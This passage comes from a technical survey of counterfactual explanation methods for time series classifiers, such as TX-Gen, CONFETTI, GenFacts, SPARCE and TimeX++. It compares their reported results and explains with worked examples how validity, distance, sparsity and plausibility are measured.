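TX-Gen, by Huang and colleagues, reduces the search much further because each candidate is just three whole numbers: the start of a window, its end, and which of four reference series to use. The references are the four training series with class probabilities closest to the query's among those predicted to belong to another class. TX-Gen fits a simple autoregressive model, which predicts each value from the preceding ones, to the difference between the reference and the query. It then adds the smoothed difference to the query inside the window, rather than copying the reference directly.

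A GunPoint series has 11,175 possible windows, and pairing each with each of four references gives 44,700 candidates. With its published settings, TX-Gen evaluates about 20,000 candidates over 50 generations, so trying all 44,700 would take only a little more than twice as long. Evolutionary search is more useful on a dataset such as ACSF1, where each series has 1,460 steps and there are over four million candidates.

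TX-Gen produced valid counterfactuals for every query on seven UCR datasets with two classifiers. On GunPoint, it changed 5% of the values with one classifier and 12% with the other, compared with 17% and 24% for TSEvo. Like TimeX, TX-Gen is limited by its simplicity, because each counterfactual changes only one window, even if the classes differ in two places.

TSEvo's validity in the same tests was only 7% to 56%, but this is weak evidence against the algorithm. With one of the two classifiers, TSEvo and Native Guide had identical validity rates on the three two-class datasets (35%, 50% and 50%). Methods this different are unlikely to match so closely by chance, and a fault in how the experiment handled class labels could produce this pattern.

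### CONFETTI: narrowing the search first

CONFETTI, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026, uses the classifier to restrict the evolutionary search to a promising part of the series. It has four stages:

1. **Neighbour.** Find the nearest training series that the classifier assigns to another class with a probability of at least θ. If there is none, stop.
2. **Salient subsequence.** Compute the neighbour's class activation map and find the window with the highest total weight, beginning with a length of two steps.
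3. **Substitution.** Copy the neighbour's values in that window into all channels of the query. If the target probability is below θ, lengthen the window and try again.
4. **Optimisation.** Within the final window, search for masks that copy only some of the values. The aims are a high target probability, few changed values and a small distance, and every solution must keep the probability at θ or above. Then shorten the window and repeat until no solution remains.

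The third stage is close to Native Guide extended to several channels, and its result is crude because it changes every channel. The fourth stage removes the unnecessary copies using NSGA-III, a successor to NSGA-II that keeps the candidates varied by spreading them around fixed reference points. The final counterfactual provably never changes more values than the substitution did, because the search only edits windows that are at most as long as the original window.

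If the classifier has no class activation map, CONFETTI skips the second and third stages and searches the whole series. It then needs only the classifier's outputs, but the search starts without the results of those stages.

*Counterfactual Explainable AI (XAI) Method for Deep Learning-Based Multivariate Time Series Classification* compares CONFETTI with CoMTE, SETS and TSEvo on seven multivariate UEA datasets: ArticularyWordRecognition, BasicMotions, ERing, Epilepsy, Libras, NATOPS and RacketSports. The classifiers were a fully convolutional network and a residual network. The table gives the averages for the fully convolutional network. It shows the share of values changed, calculated from the share left unchanged that the researchers report. Confidence is 1 minus the probability of the original class.

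| Method | Validity | Confidence | Share changed | L1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoMTE | 0.93 | 0.86 | 46% | 284 |
| SETS | 0.77 | 0.76 | 98% | 924 |
| TSEvo | 0.80 | 0.80 | 99% | 955 |
| CONFETTI, θ = 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 15% | 112 |
| CONFETTI, θ = 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 19% | 146 |

In the last two rows, raising the required probability θ from 0.51 to 0.95 increased the share changed by only four percentage points. Chukwu and colleagues had found that noise easily undoes counterfactuals that lie just across the decision boundary. A higher θ looks like a way to move them away from the boundary with little extra change, though the CONFETTI experiments did not test this.

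The comparison with TSEvo is less convincing. The researchers limited TSEvo to 100 iterations, but FZI Forschungszentrum Informatik's documentation for the software package they used gives 500 as the default and uses 500 in the GunPoint example on its *TSEvo* page. Even with so few iterations, it is odd that TSEvo changed 99% of the values. If its population starts from copies of the query, many candidates should still have few changes after a short run. In tests by Huang and colleagues, TSEvo changed between 13% and 70% of the values. The implementation or the choice of the final candidate may be responsible for the higher figure.

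The experiments did not compare CONFETTI with its closest competitor, Multi-SpaCE, which also optimises several aims at once for multivariate series. They also do not show which method produces the most plausible counterfactuals, because all the methods scored 0.99 on the plausibility measure, which is based on the classes of a counterfactual's five nearest neighbours.

### Classifier calls and long series

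Each new candidate requires a run of the classifier. With tscf-eval's default settings, TSEvo needs about 5,000 runs for one query, far more than a gradient search with a few hundred steps. But if the classifier does not provide gradients, estimating them for Glacier can take 15,000 runs. The classifier can also process a whole generation of candidates in one batch, which saves time on a graphics processor.

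Schlegel and Seidl put the computing time of evolutionary methods at minutes to hours per query, depending on the population size and the length of the series. That may be acceptable for an engineer studying last week's fault, but not for a nurse waiting for an explanation of an alarm. A longer series slows each run and gives the search more places to look. TSEvo's longest window, 20 steps, covers 13% of a GunPoint series but less than 1% of a HandOutlines series, which has 2,709 steps. If the decisive part is long, the search needs many favorable mutations to replace it. Larger windows would help, but they would make the edits coarser.

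### Choosing from the front

Most uses still require someone to pick one counterfactual from the front, usually with weights. Refoyo and Luengo use four fixed weights (0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2). CONFETTI multiplies confidence by α and sparsity by 1 − α, and leaves distance out of the final choice. If the software shows the front to the user, they can change these weights after seeing the candidates without repeating the search, which a weighted loss doesn't allow.

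A large front may also contain less variety than its size suggests. Schlegel and Seidl describe a sensor recording from the FordA dataset for which an evolutionary method might offer two counterfactuals, one that changes a segment around step 100 and another that changes a valley around step 250. An engineer could connect these with different physical events. But NSGA-II measures crowding by the candidates' scores and ignores where the changes are. If the two counterfactuals have nearly the same probability, distance and share of the series changed, it may discard one as redundant. It can also keep several versions of the first edit that differ by only a few time steps, if their scores are further apart. The diversity score that Huang and colleagues use can overstate variety too, because it counts every valid counterfactual that is not identical to another.

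## How can a trained generator produce counterfactuals?

The searches described so far start from scratch for every query, and those that edit raw values need an extra loss term or segments of real data to keep the result realistic. A generator, a neural network that has learned to output time series, can help with both problems. Some methods still search for each query, but in an autoencoder's latent space, so that every candidate passes through a decoder that has learned the shapes of real series. Others train a network once to turn any query into a counterfactual without a new search.

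### LatentCF++: a search among latent numbers

LatentCF++, the predecessor of Glacier, adapts an image method called LatentCF to time series. It has three steps:

1. The encoder compresses the query into a short list of numbers.
2. The decoder turns the list back into a series, and the classifier computes the target probability for that series.
3. If the probability is below 0.5, the method adjusts the numbers by a gradient step and returns to step 2.

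The six-value example shows how this differs from editing the values directly. Suppose the autoencoder describes every series with two numbers, a and b, and the decoder computes

a · (0, 0.2, 1, 1, 0.4, 0.2) + b · (0, 0.5, 0, −0.5, −1, −1)

At a = 5 and b = 0, the decoder outputs the Gun query 0, 1, 5, 5, 2, 1. At a = 5 and b = 2, it outputs the Point neighbour 0, 2, 5, 4, 0, −1. The classifier's score is 2.6a − 5.5b, which must drop below 6 for the class to change to Point. Each gradient step therefore lowers a slightly and raises b by about twice as much. At a = 4.5 and b = 1.05, the score is 5.9 and the decoded counterfactual is 0, 1.43, 4.5, 3.98, 0.75, −0.15. The Wachter objective had produced a spike here, with the fifth value far below the sixth. This decoder cannot output such a spike unless a is negative.

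On 40 two-class UCR datasets, LatentCF++ reached an average validity of 99.2% with a convolutional autoencoder, while LatentCF stayed below 20%. Both methods search a latent space, so the latent space cannot explain this gap. Unlike LatentCF, LatentCF++ uses Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each value it optimises, and checks that the probability has crossed 0.5. Plain gradient descent on the raw values also stayed below 20%, but the experiments did not include Adam on raw values, so they don't show how much the latent space contributes to validity.

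The choice of autoencoder affected how close the counterfactuals were to the query. On the 20 larger datasets, the average distance was 0.39 with the convolutional autoencoder and 2.54 with one made of LSTM layers, which process a series step by step. The LSTM version also had the highest reconstruction error on most datasets.

LASTS, the method in *Explaining Any Time Series Classifier*, uses a latent space to produce rules as well as examples. It generates latent points, some for the query's class and some for another, and fits a small decision tree to them. It then decodes the points that follow the tree's rules and fits a second tree to the decoded series using shapelets. The user gets example series from both classes and a rule that lists which shapelets a series must and must not contain to receive the class. Both trees only approximate the classifier near the query, so the rule can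 be wrong even if the examples are valid.

### Why decoding changes more than intended

The classifier in the six-value example uses only the last three values, but the latent search also changed the second value from 1 to 1.43 and the third from 5 to 4.5. This happened because the decoder produces all six values from two latent numbers, so the values cannot all vary independently. The same limit applies when a decoder produces several hundred values from 40 latent numbers.

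Such ties are useful if real series have them too. If every real movement with a lower end also has a higher start, a counterfactual that left the start unchanged would be unrealistic. But a reader who assumes that every visible change helped flip the class will be wrong about the second and third values.

Compression causes further changes. Suppose the query began with 0.3 instead of 0. The decoder always outputs 0 at that step, so the counterfactual would show a change there even if the search had not altered a or b. In the worst case, compression alone flips the class, and the explanation consists entirely of reconstruction error. A program can check for this by first decoding the query's own latent numbers. Comparing the counterfactual with this reconstruction, rather than with the original query, shows what the search changed.

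### GenFacts: separating the classes first

An autoencoder that only learns to rebuild its input may mix the classes together in its latent space. Seifi, Ibrahimi and colleagues (2025), in *GenFacts*, train theirs to keep the classes apart. They use a variational autoencoder, which encodes each series as a small cloud of latent points instead of a single one. The training loss has four parts:

- The reconstruction error is the squared difference between a series and its decoded version.
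- A regularisation term keeps the clouds close to a standard normal distribution centred on zero, so that points between the training series also tend to decode into sensible shapes.
- A consistency term penalises the autoencoder if the classifier gives the decoded series different probabilities from the original. This directly discourages reconstruction errors that flip the class.
- A contrastive term pulls series of the same class together in the latent space and pushes different classes apart.

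The search then starts from a prototype, the average latent point of the k nearest neighbours from the target class. From there, gradient steps minimise

−log p + 0.5 · ‖x′ − x‖² + 0.001 · ‖z‖²

Here p is the target probability, x′ the decoded series, x the query and z the latent point. The last term keeps z near the centre of the latent space. LatentCF++ starts at the query and moves towards the target class, while GenFacts starts from the target-class prototype and moves towards the query. Seifi and colleagues first tried starting from the query, but found that starting from the prototype gave a higher success rate and needed fewer steps.

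The main test of GenFacts used radar recordings of five hand gestures, such as a push and a swipe to the left. The channels include distance and velocity, which are physically related. The table compares GenFacts with three of its five competitors.

| Method | Distance from query | Validity | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoMTE | 63.4 | 100% | 68.8% |
| TSEvo | 50.6 | 100% | 3.1% |
| Multi-SpaCE | 28.8 | 100% | 71.9% |
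| GenFacts | 97.5 | 100% | 87.5% |

A counterfactual counts as plausible here if a group of isolation forests does not classify it as an outlier and its distance from the training series is within the usual range of distances between those series. Both measures use summary features, such as averages and correlations, so the distances are not comparable with those in other experiments.

The 18.7-point improvement in plausibility that Seifi and colleagues report for GenFacts is its lead over CoMTE. Its lead over Multi-SpaCE is 15.6 points, and Multi-SpaCE's counterfactuals were more than three times closer to the query than those from GenFacts. All the plausibility figures are multiples of 1/32, so the test may have used as few as 32 gestures, in which case the lead over Multi-SpaCE is five gestures. Five human evaluators also rated the GenFacts counterfactuals the most interpretable.

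The most informative test removed one term of the search at a time. Without the term for the target class, 81% of the counterfactuals were still valid, so the prototype causes most of the class changes. Removing the last term lowered plausibility to 68.8%, the same as CoMTE's.

### CELT: local edits in a clustered latent space

GenFacts may change the whole series. *Counterfactual Explanations via Latent Structure for Time Series Classification* (Yamaguchi, Kaji and colleagues, AISTATS 2026) presents CELT, which tries to keep the edits local while still using a latent space.

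In its development phase, CELT learns a latent space in which series of the desired class form clusters and all other series lie further away. Unlike TimeX's single average, several clusters can represent a class with several typical shapes. In the deployment phase, CELT edits as few segments of the query as possible, using the clusters to guide where its latent representation should move.

In an earlier method, Yamaguchi, Ueno and colleagues also restricted the edits to certain intervals. They optimised the intervals and the counterfactual together, and tested the method on 35 UCR datasets.

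A latent space can allow local edits. In the six-value example, suppose one pair of latent numbers controlled only the first three values and another pair only the last three. A search that changed only the second pair would leave the first three values unchanged, apart from any compression error.

CELT also works with classifiers that have no gradients and with one-class models, which learn from a single class and reject everything else. A factory might train such a model on recordings of healthy machines because it has few recordings of faults. A counterfactual would show how a rejected recording must change for the model to accept it. Yamaguchi and colleagues use one formulation for both kinds of model and report that CELT is effective on UCR datasets.

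In the doctoral dissertation *Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Classification*, Li (2026) instead aims for realistic shapes by using a diffusion model. This type of generator learns to turn noise into realistic data by removing the noise in many small steps.

### SPARCE: a network that outputs the edit

*Generating Sparse Counterfactual Explanations For Multivariate Time Series* (Lang, Ilg and colleagues, 2022) presents SPARCE, a generative adversarial network that produces counterfactuals without any search after training. It consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator receives a query and outputs a change for every value, and adding these changes to the query gives the counterfactual. The discriminator learns to distinguish counterfactuals from real series of the target class. The generator's loss falls when the discriminator classifies the counterfactual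 as real and when the classifier assigns it to the target class. The loss rises with the L1 distance from the query, the number of changed values and sudden jumps between the changes at neighbouring time steps.

An ordinary output layer would almost never produce a change of exactly zero, so every value would move at least slightly. SPARCE's generator instead outputs two numbers for each value, sets any negative one to zero, and subtracts the second from the first to get the change. For example, outputs of 0.5 and −0.2 give a change of 0.5, while −0.1 and −0.2 give exactly zero.

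Lang and colleagues tested SPARCE on ball-catching movements, phone motion data and a synthetic dataset called Moving Box. CounteRGAN, the closest competitor, also outputs changes to the input but lacks SPARCE's special output layer.

| Dataset | Share changed, SPARCE | Share changed, CounteRGAN | L1 distance, SPARCE | L1 distance, CounteRGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catching | 27% | 100% | 0.09 | 0.12 |
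| Phone motion | 22% | 100% | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| Moving Box | 30% | 100% | 0.40 | 0.59 |

Most of the sparsity comes from the output layer. Without the loss terms for the number of changed values and for jumps, SPARCE still changed only 32%, 22% and 26% of the values. The share of values changed also depended on the target class. On the phone data, it was 22% when the target was walking upstairs and 45% when it was jogging.

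These results did not carry over to the radar gestures. In the tests by Seifi and colleagues, 94.5% of SPARCE's counterfactuals were valid but none were plausible, and they were more than four times as far from the query as GenFacts' counterfactuals. Adversarial training is sensitive to its settings, so a different configuration might have produced better results.

### CounTS: holding hidden causes fixed

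*Self-Interpretable Time Series Prediction with Counterfactual Explanations* (Yan and Wang, 2023) introduces CounTS, which also learns a generative model in advance but still runs a gradient search for each query. CounTS is self-interpretable, meaning it makes the predictions it explains, so a hospital could not use it to explain a classifier it already has.

CounTS is designed to rule out changes that a person could not make. Yan and Wang give the example of predicting sleep stages from breathing. Older people breathe less regularly and spend less time in deep sleep, so age influences both the signal and the stage. An explanation that gave a 60-year-old the breathing of a 50-year-old would be useless as advice. CounTS assumes that hidden variables such as age affect both the representation of the signal and the predicted stage. It infers these variables from the recording and the prediction,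 holds them fixed, and searches for a breathing signal that would lead to the target stage.

This was tested on pairs of consecutive 30-second segments, with a new stage requested for the second segment only. Ideally the first segment would stay the same, so the measure was the change in the second segment divided by the change in the first. Over three sleep datasets, the average ratio was 1.34 for CounTS, 1.18 for CounteRGAN and 1.16 for a version of the Wachter objective. CounTS did best, but it still changed the first segment about three quarters as much as the second. About 89% of its counterfactuals reached the target stage, similar to the other two methods.

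The benefit depends on the causal assumptions. Yan and Wang prove that the model can identify the effect of changing the signal if their causal graph is right and the model infers the hidden variables correctly. The model does not require those variables to correspond to age, and Yan and Wang say only that the variables may capture features such as a person's breathing frequency.

### Learning a policy for all queries

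In November 2026, Li and colleagues combined the two uses of a generator in *Scalable Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series via Policy Learning*. Their method works in a latent space, but a trained network chooses the new latent point in one step. They train this network by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives rewards for good ones. Each training attempt goes as follows:

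1. Encode a training series and choose a target class.
2. Give the latent numbers, the predicted class and the target class to a network called the actor, which outputs new latent numbers. Add random noise, so that the method also tries nearby options.
3. Decode the result and run the classifier. The reward is 1 if the classifier predicts the target class and 0 otherwise.
4. Store the attempt, so that later updates can reuse it.

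Each attempt here ends after one action, so the problem is a contextual bandit. In most reinforcement learning, an action leads to a new situation and further actions.

The reward alone gives the actor no direction in which to improve. In the six-value example, a = 4.5 and b = 1.05 gives a reward of 1, while a = 4.7 and b = 0.9 gives 0, and a small change to either pair does not change the reward. A second network, the critic, therefore learns to predict the reward from the stored attempts. Its prediction rises smoothly from the second pair to the first, so the actor can follow its slope. The method needs only the classifier's predicted classes, not its gradients.

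The actor's loss is

−Q + 0.5 · ‖x′ − x‖₁ + ‖x′ − x‖₂²

where Q is the critic's predicted reward. Since the reward is at most 1, distances summed over a long series would easily outweigh it and favour leaving the query unchanged. The implementation presumably averages them over the time steps.

Li and colleagues trained the method for 50,000 steps on each of 13 UCR datasets. It changed the predicted class for 95% of the queries on average, and for 80% to 100% on most datasets. TimeX and Info-CELS often came close to 100% but fell below 70% on some datasets, and the latent version of Glacier fell to 0% on some. All 13 datasets have two classes, so the experiments did not test whether one policy can generate counterfactuals for many target classes. Four of the datasets are GunPoint or variants of it, which makes the selection less varied.

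However, the policy's counterfactuals were farther from the query on L1 and L2 than those from the Wachter objective, TimeX and Info-CELS, because decoding spreads the policy's changes over the series. On the maximum distance, the policy ranked behind the Wachter objective and about level with TimeX and Info-CELS, so its changes are broad but not extreme.

In return, the policy's counterfactuals looked more like the training data than the competitors' did. Their outlier scores stayed below 0.35 with an isolation forest and below 0.1 with a one-class support vector machine, while the competitors' isolation forest scores ranged from 0 to 1. With the local outlier factor, the policy did only slightly better than the methods that edit raw values. On GunPoint, its counterfactuals kept the rise and fall of the hand but had some irregularities, which Li and colleagues attribute partly to the autoencoder.

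Reusing stored attempts made the counterfactuals more realistic. Without reuse, between 50% and 99% of predictions changed, depending on the dataset, and even the valid counterfactuals had clearly worse outlier scores. The distances stayed almost the same.

### TimeX++: a mask and a change

*Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* introduced TimeX++ in August 2026. TimeX++ builds on TimeX, a method that produces saliency maps. It is unrelated to the 2022 method also called TimeX, which pulls the query towards a DTW average.

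An information bottleneck keeps as little of the input as possible while preserving what is needed for the prediction. TimeX++ trains one network to select these values with a mask M and a second to propose a change E for each value. The counterfactual is

x′ = x + M · E

Values where M is zero stay unchanged, so this generator avoids the side effects of decoding a whole series. The training loss also penalises large or fragmented masks, and counterfactuals whose distribution differs from that of the data.

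The table shows the results on a heartbeat dataset, with a transformer network as the classifier.

| Method | Validity | Target probability | Share changed | L1 distance | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoMTE | 1.00 | 0.94 | 100% | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| AB-CF | 1.00 | 0.84 | 70% | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| M-CELS | 0.23 | 0.24 | 2% | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| CONFETTI | 0.98 | 0.51 | 29% | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| TimeX++ | 0.85 | 0.85 | 8% | 0.25 | 0.77 |

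On these heartbeats, the L2 distance of TimeX++ is twice that of CoMTE, and its L1 distance is not substantially lower than that of AB-CF. This contradicts the paper's claim that TimeX++ has a substantially lower distance than both methods. TimeX++ changes few values, but it moves each one on average roughly ten times as far as CoMTE does. The results were better on the Epilepsy dataset of brain recordings, with a validity of 0.95, 14% of the values changed and an L1 distance well below those of CoMTE and AB-CF.

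More than 80% of its counterfactuals on two synthetic datasets also kept the target class when noise was added to half of the time steps. CoMTE was about as robust, but CONFETTI's validity dropped sharply, probably because its counterfactuals had target-class probabilities close to 0.5.

### What training costs

After training, the policy and TimeX++ each need a single pass through their networks per query. TimeX++ was more than 100 times faster at this stage than the fastest competitor. Whether a generator saves time overall depends on the number of queries. If training takes an hour and the search it replaces takes ten seconds per query, the generator saves time after about 360 queries. In tests by Li and colleagues, training took up most of the total time on small datasets such as Coffee and GunPoint, where the searches could be faster, while the policy was the fastest method on large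 datasets such as FordA and Wafer. TimeX++ takes longer to train when there are more classes.

In the LatentCF++ experiments, good networks were hard to train on fewer than 500 series. The policy seems to work with fewer, since nine of its 13 datasets have 150 training series or fewer, and Chinatown has only 20. But a decoder trained on 20 series may output little more than variations on them, and an outlier detector trained on the same 20 would accept these. Good plausibility scores on such a dataset are therefore weak evidence that the generator can represent rare but real patterns.

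When someone updates the classifier, most of these generators need new training as well:

| Method | New search for each query | What to retrain for a new classifier |
|---|---|---|
| LatentCF++ | Yes | Nothing |
| GenFacts | Yes | The autoencoder |
| SPARCE | No | The generator and discriminator |
| Policy learning | No | The actor and critic |
| TimeX++ | No | Both networks |

If the classifier is replaced, LatentCF++ and the policy method can both keep their autoencoders, which are trained only on the data. The policy method's actor and critic need retraining because they were trained on the old classifier's outputs.

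CFWoT, a reinforcement learning method by Sun, Aoki and Wilson, instead learns afresh for each query and needs no training data, so nothing has to be retrained when the classifier changes. This suits a user who has access to a classifier but not to the patient records used to train it. The drawbacks are that every explanation takes a new round of learning and that, without real series, the method cannot directly learn what a realistic result looks like.

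### Does the counterfactual explain the classifier or the generator?

A trained generator can introduce changes that don't affect the classifier's decision. If every counterfactual for a Gun series ends in the same dip, the classifier may depend on that dip, or the decoder may add it to every Point series. As with feature-based edits, running the classifier on the finished counterfactual cannot show which explanation is right. A better check is to restore the query's original values one part at a time and see whether the class changes back. In the six-value example, restoring the second and third values would leave the score at 5.9, which shows that the classifier ignored them.

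Synthetic data allow a more direct test, because the researcher knows which values determine the class. On the Moving Box dataset, SPARCE mostly changed the decisive region, while CounteRGAN changed both that region and many irrelevant values. A good generator can therefore change mostly the values the classifier uses, at least when the classifier has learned the intended pattern.

A trained generator can make it harder to discover that a classifier has learned the wrong pattern. Suppose a network recognises abnormal heartbeats by a faint hum from one hospital's recording equipment. An autoencoder usually smooths out such details, so a search in its latent space cannot add or remove the hum alone. The search has to flip the class through another change, such as a different heartbeat shape, and the result may look medically sensible. A search on the raw values could flip the class by removing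 the hum. The resulting counterfactual would look strange but be more useful for finding the fault.

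## How are validity, proximity, sparsity and plausibility measured?

Researchers broadly agree on the four criteria for a good counterfactual, but they use different formulas for them, so the same counterfactual can get very different scores in two papers. A series with ten time steps is enough to show how:

x = (0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0)

x′ = (0, 0, 1, 2, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0.005)

The query x has a peak at the fifth step. The counterfactual x′ cuts the peak off and also raises the last value by 0.005, a change too small to see in a plot. Suppose a classifier with the classes peak, plateau and flat labels x a peak, and the target class is plateau. It gives x′ probabilities of 0.44 for peak, 0.45 for plateau and 0.11 for flat.

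| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| L1 distance | 2 + 1 + 0.005 | 3.005 |
| L2 distance | √(2² + 1² + 0.005²) | 2.24 |
| Maximum distance | The largest of 2, 1 and 0.005 | 2 |
| Share of values changed | 3 of 10 | 30% |
| Share changed, without invisible changes | 2 of 10 | 20% |
| Changed segments | Steps 5 to 6, and step 10 | 2 |
| Changed segments, without invisible changes | Steps 5 to 6 | 1 |

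### Validity

x′ is valid by the usual definitions, because it has left the peak class and reached the plateau class. With more than two classes, a counterfactual can leave its original class without reaching the target. If the probabilities were 0.30 for peak, 0.33 for plateau and 0.37 for flat, the classifier would label x′ flat. Kostrzewa and colleagues and Refoyo and Luengo would still count it as valid, since their formulas accept any change of class. A user who wanted to know what would turn the series into a plateau would have no answer.

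The choice of target class also affects the validity rate. Kan and colleagues, like *M-CELS*, target the class with the second-highest probability. This is usually the easiest class to reach, so a high validity rate with this target does not mean that a method can reach a class the user has picked.

Some papers report the target probability, which is 0.45 for x′. *M-CELS* uses the average target probability as its validity score and treats an average below 0.5 for one competitor, an implementation of the Wachter objective, as a sign that the competitor's counterfactuals are invalid. A probability below 0.5 necessarily means failure only when there are two classes, and all seven datasets in that experiment have at least four. With more classes, a counterfactual can reach its target at a lower probability, as x′ does at 0.45. An average can also hide failures. In a two-class problem, ten counterfactuals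 at 0.55 are all valid, but five at 1 and five at 0.1 have the same average and include five failures.

A validity rate also depends on its denominator. If a method receives 100 queries and returns 80 counterfactuals, 72 of which reach the target class, its validity is 72% when measured over queries and 90% when measured over returned counterfactuals. Li and colleagues divide by the number of test series in their policy-learning experiments. *IMFACT* (2026), which introduces a method that swaps oscillating components between series, likewise reports the share of queries for which the method finds a valid counterfactual. Chukwu and colleagues report the numbers of discovered, invalid and valid counterfactuals separately, so readers can calculate either rate.

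Small test sets make these rates imprecise. *IMFACT* uses 50 queries per dataset, so each query accounts for two percentage points. If a method succeeds on 80% of 50 random queries, the 95% margin of error is about 11 points. A five-point gap between two methods on one such dataset is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

### Proximity

The choice of distance affects which counterfactual counts as closest to x. If a method lowered all ten values of x by 0.3, the L1 distance would be 3, almost the same as for x′. But the L2 distance would be 0.95 instead of 2.24, and the maximum distance 0.3 instead of 2. Spreading smaller changes over more values therefore gives a closer counterfactual under L2 and the maximum distance.

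The maximum distance helps to find spikes. Delaney and colleagues suggest using it to diagnose erratic values, and Kan and colleagues treat a high maximum distance as a sign of abrupt change. But a high maximum distance doesn't prove that there is a spike, because lowering 20 neighbouring values by 2 gives the same maximum distance as lowering a single value by 2.

L1 and L2 also grow with the size of the series. In the experiments by Kostrzewa and colleagues, the average L1 distance of their own method was more than 500 times larger on Cricket (475.9) than on ItalyPowerDemand (0.869). But a Cricket series has 7,182 values and an ItalyPowerDemand series has 24, so the distances per value are 0.066 and 0.036. Lang and colleagues avoid this problem by dividing the distance by the number of time steps and channels. Jutte and colleagues use the root mean squared error, which is the L2 distance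 divided by the square root of the number of values. For x′ it is 0.71.

Delaney and colleagues divide the counterfactual's distance from the query by the query's distance to its nearest unlike neighbour, which also makes datasets easier to compare. Suppose the nearest plateau in the training set is (0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0). Its distance from x is 4 by L1, 2.45 by L2 and 2 by the maximum distance. The relative distances of x′ are then 0.75, 0.91 and 1, so x′ is no closer to x than the neighbour is by the maximum distance.

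All three distances compare values at the same time step, so they penalise small shifts in time. Suppose another series has the same peak as x, but one step later: (0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0, 0). Its L1 distance from x is 6 and its L2 distance is 2.45, both larger than the distances for x′, even though it keeps the peak that x′ has lost. Under DTW, the shifted series is closer to x than x′ is, because DTW can align the two peaks exactly. This gives the shifted series a distance of 0, while x′ is at a distance of about 1 because it has no value that matches the 3 in x.

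This tolerance is a drawback for datasets such as Chinatown, where each series contains one day's hourly pedestrian counts and the time of a peak helps distinguish weekends from weekdays.

### Sparsity and invisible changes

The standard sparsity score is the share of values that differ at all between the query and the counterfactual. For a series with N channels and T time steps, it is

(1/NT) · Σ 1(xₜ,c ≠ x′ₜ,c)

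where 1(…) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. This makes the change of 0.005 in x′ count as much as the change of 2.

Kan and colleagues argue that this count does not match what people see. A table of loan data can list every change, but readers usually judge a changed time series from a plot. The Wachter counterfactual for GunPoint with only two visible changes, for example, has a sparsity score of 1.0. They therefore count a change only if

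|xₜ,c − x′ₜ,c| ≥ τ · range(x)

where range(x) is the difference between the query's highest and lowest values and τ is 0.0025, or 0.25%. The range of the ten-step series x is 3, so the threshold is 0.0075 and the change of 0.005 no longer counts. The GunPoint score falls from 1.0 to 0.013, which is two of 150 values.

The 0.25% threshold is based on the thickness of a printed line. A default figure in the plotting library matplotlib is 4.8 inches high, or 1,440 pixels at 300 dots per inch. A change of 0.25% moves the curve by less than four pixels, so Kan and colleagues expect the two lines to overlap. The change of 0.005 in x′ would move the curve by about 2.4 pixels. A lower threshold would make more sense on a screen where the user can zoom in.

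The formula takes one range from the whole query, so the threshold can miss changes when channels have different scales. If one channel runs from 0 to 1,000 and another from 0 to 1, the threshold is 2.5, and even reversing the second channel completely would not count as a change. Using a separate range for each channel would avoid this.

It is fair to ignore invisible changes only if the classifier's decision does not depend on them. Kan and colleagues check this with a sensitivity test, which restores the query's original values wherever the change is below the threshold, keeps the visible changes, and runs the classifier again. If the class differs from the counterfactual's, the counterfactual is sensitive. For x′, the test restores the last value to 0. Suppose this moves the probabilities to 0.45 for peak and 0.44 for plateau. The classifier again labels the series a peak, so x′ is sensitive.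 A reader who saw the plot would wrongly conclude that cutting off the peak was enough to change the class.

The plot of one of TSEvo's counterfactuals for GunPoint appears to show two edits, one on the falling edge of the curve and one near the end. The counterfactual also has an invisible change at step 35, and when Kan and colleagues undid it, the network returned to its original prediction.

A counterfactual can be sensitive even when the visible changes account for most of the movement towards the decision boundary. In the ten-step example, cutting off the peak brought the series almost to the boundary, and the last 0.005 pushed it across. Kan and colleagues suspect that optimisation-based methods often produce sensitive counterfactuals because they stop close to the boundary. If so, requiring a higher target probability should reduce the problem.

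### Segments and smoothness

Like Delaney and colleagues, Bahri and colleagues hold that changes to single, dispersed time steps are not meaningful, and many papers therefore count the changed segments. Without a threshold, this count can give a bad counterfactual a good score. The GunPoint counterfactual with 150 altered values gets the best possible score, one segment, because all its changes are connected.

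A threshold can also split one edit into several segments. When Kan and colleagues used the complete nearest unlike neighbour as a counterfactual for a GunPoint series, the two curves coincided at a few points, which raised the segment count to three. They now ignore gaps of up to 1% of the series length, which brings the count back to one. This did not fix another example, in which Native Guide copied a single window but the count was still two because the new curve stayed close to the old one for a longer stretch around the peak.

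Refoyo and Luengo point out that a method can get a low segment count by replacing one very long stretch. They therefore normalise the segment count and the share of the series changed, and average the two. Their printed formula counts only segments that begin after the first time step, so a counterfactual that replaces the entire series would have zero segments unless the code treats this case separately.

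Lang and colleagues measure smoothness as the L2 distance between the changes at neighbouring time steps, so a lower value means a smoother edit. In x′, the changes of −2 and −1 are adjacent, which gives √(2² + 1² + 1²) ≈ 2.45 before dividing by the number of values. If they were several steps apart, the result would be √(2² + 2² + 1² + 1²) ≈ 3.16, although the distances from the query and the share of values changed would stay the same. Because the measure applies to the edit and not to the resulting series, removing a spike from a noisy query counts as rough even though the counterfactual is smoother than the query.

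Segment counts and smoothness rest on the assumption that meaningful events are continuous. Kan and colleagues give the Earthquakes dataset as an exception, because its series consist of isolated peaks separated by zeros. A good counterfactual for such a series may have to change several individual time steps.

### Plausibility

Plausibility is harder to measure because nobody has a complete description of what real series look like. Some researchers have used proximity as a substitute, but Delaney and colleagues found it a poor one, since counterfactuals very close to the query could still contain erratic spikes. Researchers usually compare the counterfactual with the training data, in many different ways.

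| Measure | What it calculates | What it can get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | How few random splits separate the series from the training data | It can miss an unusual combination of individually common values |
| Local outlier factor | Whether the training data are sparser around the series than around its neighbours | It can flag a normal shape at an unusual time |
| One-class support vector machine | Whether the series lies inside a boundary around the training data | The result depends heavily on how tightly the settings draw the boundary |
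| Autoencoder error | How badly a trained autoencoder rebuilds the series | It can accept a simple shape that is easy to rebuild but never occurs |
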